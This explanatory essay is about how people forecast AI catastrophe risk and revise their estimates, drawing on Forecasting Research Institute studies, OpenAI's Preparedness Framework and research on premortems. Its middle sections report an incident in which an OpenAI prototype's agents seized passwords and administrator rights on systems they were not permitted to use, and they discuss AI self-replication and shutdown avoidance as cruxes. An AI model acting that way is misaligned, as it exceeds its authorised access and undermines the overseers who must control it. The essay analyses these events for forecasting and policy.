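The institute scored a question by how much of a person's uncertainty its answer could be expected to remove. For a credence p, the usual logarithmic measure of uncertainty is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The score is the expected fall in H, as a percentage of its present value. A question scores 100% if its answer would settle the matter and zero if its answer would change nothing. An event therefore scores low if it would be shocking but is almost impossible, or if it is likely but would not change the person's estimate.

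Based on the superforecasters' answers, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The scores were still low. The best question for 2030 was the same in both groups, and it scored only 3.6% among superforecasters and 1.3% among experts. It described a loss of administrative control, in which AI systems shut many people in some country out of ordinary life, for example by stopping 5% of adults from voting in a national election or freezing the assets of 1% of the population for more than a year.

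This agreement between the groups is much weaker than it looks, because only eight superforecasters and five experts answered the question, and one superforecaster supplied most of that group's score. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so that unlikely case accounted for half of their total risk. The question scored 25% for this person and averaged about 0.5% for the other seven. After McCaslin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no question was reliably better than any other within either group.

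The experts gave the event a 37% chance by 2030, and on average said it would nearly double their estimate of extinction risk, from about 17% to 32%. A reader asked why they were so sure a warning shot would be bad news, when it might also frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that the sample was very small, and that these experts may have thought this kind of incident would not provoke a useful response or would be hard to recover from. They may also have thought mainly about what the event would reveal, as the woman in the example did at first, and not about what people would do next.

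People are also bad at guessing what would change someone else's mind. Before the main survey, the institute asked staff and collaborators who knew the worried experts well to predict which questions those experts would find informative. For 2030, their rankings were misleading. The experts ranked second a question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which the institute had drawn at random from the bottom half of the list.

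### A debate between worried people and sceptics

A second project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested whether long discussion and well-chosen questions could bring opponents closer together. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Participants read background material, debated online and in moderated video calls, and looked for cruxes, which here meant events by 2030 that would be expected to change their estimates the most.

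A group of sceptics and a group worried about AI estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Even the small convergence was partly due to outside events, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave the growing political response to AI as the reason.

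The worried participants often forecast that particular AI policies would change their estimates very little. Within weeks, several had changed their estimates substantially because of attention from politicians. This is a problem for the whole method, which relies on people predicting their own reactions.

Answers to the question about "escalating warning shots" raise the same doubt. The question described one AI-caused event that kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion in damage, followed within three years by another that kills 100,000 or does $10 billion. When participants spent about ten minutes on it, the median worried participant said these events would raise their estimate to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar version, the median was 17%, which would be a fall from their existing estimate. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The sceptics'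 median rose from 0.32% in the quick version to 1.3% in the slow one, so on their slower answers, mass deaths would alarm them at least as much as any laboratory finding. Since an hour of thought changed both groups' answers this much, a figure that someone writes in a table after a minute's thought deserves very little trust.

One of the two best cruxes for bringing the estimates of sceptics and worried participants closer together was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues paired each sceptic with each worried participant and calculated how much closer each pair could expect their estimates to be once they knew the answer. In the median pair, one person put the risk at 0.2% and the other at 22.9%. They could expect this gap of 22.7 percentage points to shrink to about 21.5, or by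 roughly 5%.

A "yes" would widen this pair's gap to about 30 points, because the worried person would become much more worried while the sceptic's estimate would hardly change. The expected narrowing comes from a "no", which would reassure the worried person. The median sceptic would react more strongly to a "yes" than the sceptic in this pair, but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance.

Questions about 2030 may not help worried and sceptical participants agree. The median worried participant expected AI to become the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. If sceptics mostly expect the danger after 2100, very little that happens by 2030 could bring the groups together, except a sign that AI is developing far faster than sceptics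 think. A hundredfold gain in AI's efficiency within a month, the second of the two best cruxes, would be such a sign.

### Conditions that events have already met

By late 2026, at least one of the project's 2030 conditions had come true and another arguably had. The table gives each group's median answers, with the worried group first.

| Condition, by 2030 | Chance they gave it | Estimate of catastrophe if it happens | Late 2026 |
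|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a list of famous open mathematics problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | Met |
| A developer disables an AI that cost over $10 million after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 0.2% | Arguably met |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | Not established |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days | 17%, 3% | 32%, 0.25% | Not met |

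The mathematics condition is the clearest. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is on both lists named in the question. The participants had thought such a result unlikely, but neither group expected it to make them much more worried. The median worried participant expected to give a slightly lower estimate if it happened than if it didn't.

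Participants who were alarmed by the proof can compare their reaction with that forecast. The date might justify a stronger reaction than they forecast, because they had considered a solution at any time up to 2030, and one that arrives in 2026 also suggests that AI is improving quickly. If it doesn't, they either misjudged in 2023 how they would react or are overreacting now.

Whether the July incident met the second condition depends heavily on how the wording is read. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of the prototype that had done most of the damage. OpenAI hasn't published what the prototype cost, but a model of that size almost certainly cost more than $10 million. Its agents had gathered passwords and administrator rights on systems they had no permission to use. People argued all summer about whether that counts as seeking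 power or only as cheating very persistently on a test. Superforecasters in the conditional-trees project gave a similar condition only a 38% chance of being met by 2050, and on average thought that meeting it would more than double their estimate of the risk of extinction. Any of them who accept that the July incident met it would need to revise their estimates.

### Thresholds that companies write in advance

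AI companies use a version of the fourth step in their safety frameworks, but they specify an action instead of a credence. They name a dangerous capability and say what they will do if a model has it. In principle, this settles how to respond before money and embarrassment are at stake, leaving only the question of whether a model has the capability.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, sets a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks of every severity level. If OpenAI develops such a model, the framework says the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

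Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts said in late July that the Hugging Face attack showed OpenAI's models had reached this level. OpenAI did not reply when Platformer asked whether they had. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to take the incident to its safety committees under the framework after completing its own review.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* links to a report that OpenAI paused work on Astra, a different model from the one that broke into Hugging Face, after Astra passed a "critical threshold" in cyber capability. In August, OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" but still treated Astra's capabilities as a separate matter.

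People can defend either reading of the July attack. Those who think the prototype crossed the rule's threshold can point to the chain of new flaws it exploited at Hugging Face and inside OpenAI. Those who disagree can reply that two companies' systems are not "many", and that a website for sharing AI models is not critical in the way a power grid is. OpenAI could write the rule without settling these points. After the attack, it had to interpret the rule itself, and one reading would have required it to stop work.

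The rule had some use. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, whatever it called the event, and the decision on Astra suggests that a written threshold can make a company stop. The halt was meant to last only until safeguards were ready, and Zvi Mowshowitz reported the release of a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A better rule would specify an outside judge, a deadline for the ruling and what happens in doubtful cases. For example, the company could treat the threshold as met unless the judge decides otherwise. Individuals can do the same on a small scale. The woman watching for secret copies could decide now which investigators she would believe and how long the copies must have run. She should also write down why the event would worry her. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that an event can satisfy a question's wording in a harmless way that nobody had in mind, and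 a note of her reasons would help her recognise such a case without inventing an excuse.

### Premortems and detailed scenarios

A person has to imagine an event properly to know how she would react to it. One aid is the premortem, an exercise devised by psychologist Gary Klein. Before a project starts, the people involved suppose that it has already failed and write down why. For AI, someone might suppose that it is 2060 and a catastrophe has happened, then explain how.

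Some evidence suggests that imagining an event has already happened helps people think of reasons for it. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they were told it had definitely happened than when it was only a possibility. Gary Klein later described this as a 30% improvement in identifying reasons *correctly*, but the experiments did not test whether the reasons were right. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had students assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed and explained why, reduced their confidence in it more than listing its pros and cons did. The study could not show that the lower confidence was more accurate.

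Imagining an outcome also makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the result they had imagined was more probable. Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that the effect can reverse. Students who imagined catching a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to get it. Students who tried to imagine catching one with vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to get it than students who had only read the description.

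People may underestimate AI risk because they can't picture a catastrophe any more clearly than Carlsmith's vague nanobots. If they then read a gripping account of how one could happen, they may overestimate the risk, even though the account contains no new evidence.

Detail is also a problem because each added event makes a story less probable but can make it more believable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's average estimate was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%, even though a suspension with an invasion is only one of the ways a suspension could happen.

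*AI 2027* tells a detailed story with specific dates and two endings, in one of which nearly everyone dies. Such detail can lead readers to overestimate how likely the story is. If a story like this needs 12 things to happen and each has an 85% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 14% chance. When *AI 2027* was published, its lead author, Kokotajlo, already expected the main developments to come about a year later than they do in the story. But a catastrophe could happen in many other ways, so showing that this exact story is improbable isn't enough to dismiss the danger.

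Considering more scenarios doesn't automatically improve an estimate. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock described experts who worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Each possibility began to seem plausible as they considered it, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

In the conditional-trees project, seven superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four alarming events, using a form that made the probabilities add up to 100%. Their average estimate of extinction was 0.94%, compared with about 0.25% in the main survey some months earlier. Two people accounted for the increase, one going from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either the news of those months or the exercise itself could be responsible. If it was the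 exercise, the estimates alone can't show whether those two found a risk they had overlooked or the scenarios just made extinction feel more likely.

A person can reduce the distortion by imagining the opposite outcome with equal care. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who explained a second possible outcome were less swayed by the first one they had explained. So after a premortem about an AI catastrophe, she can imagine that it is 2060, very powerful AI has existed for decades and things went well, and then explain how that happened.

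She can also use stories only to estimate the credence she would hold after an event, and not the probability of the event itself. A detailed scenario helps with the first number because it makes her picture living through the event. She should get the second from elsewhere, such as how often similar things have happened, or forecasters who have not just read the story. In an exercise by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on AI policy, the organisers wrote four possible versions of the world in 2030, then drew on specialists and experienced forecasters for the probabilities.
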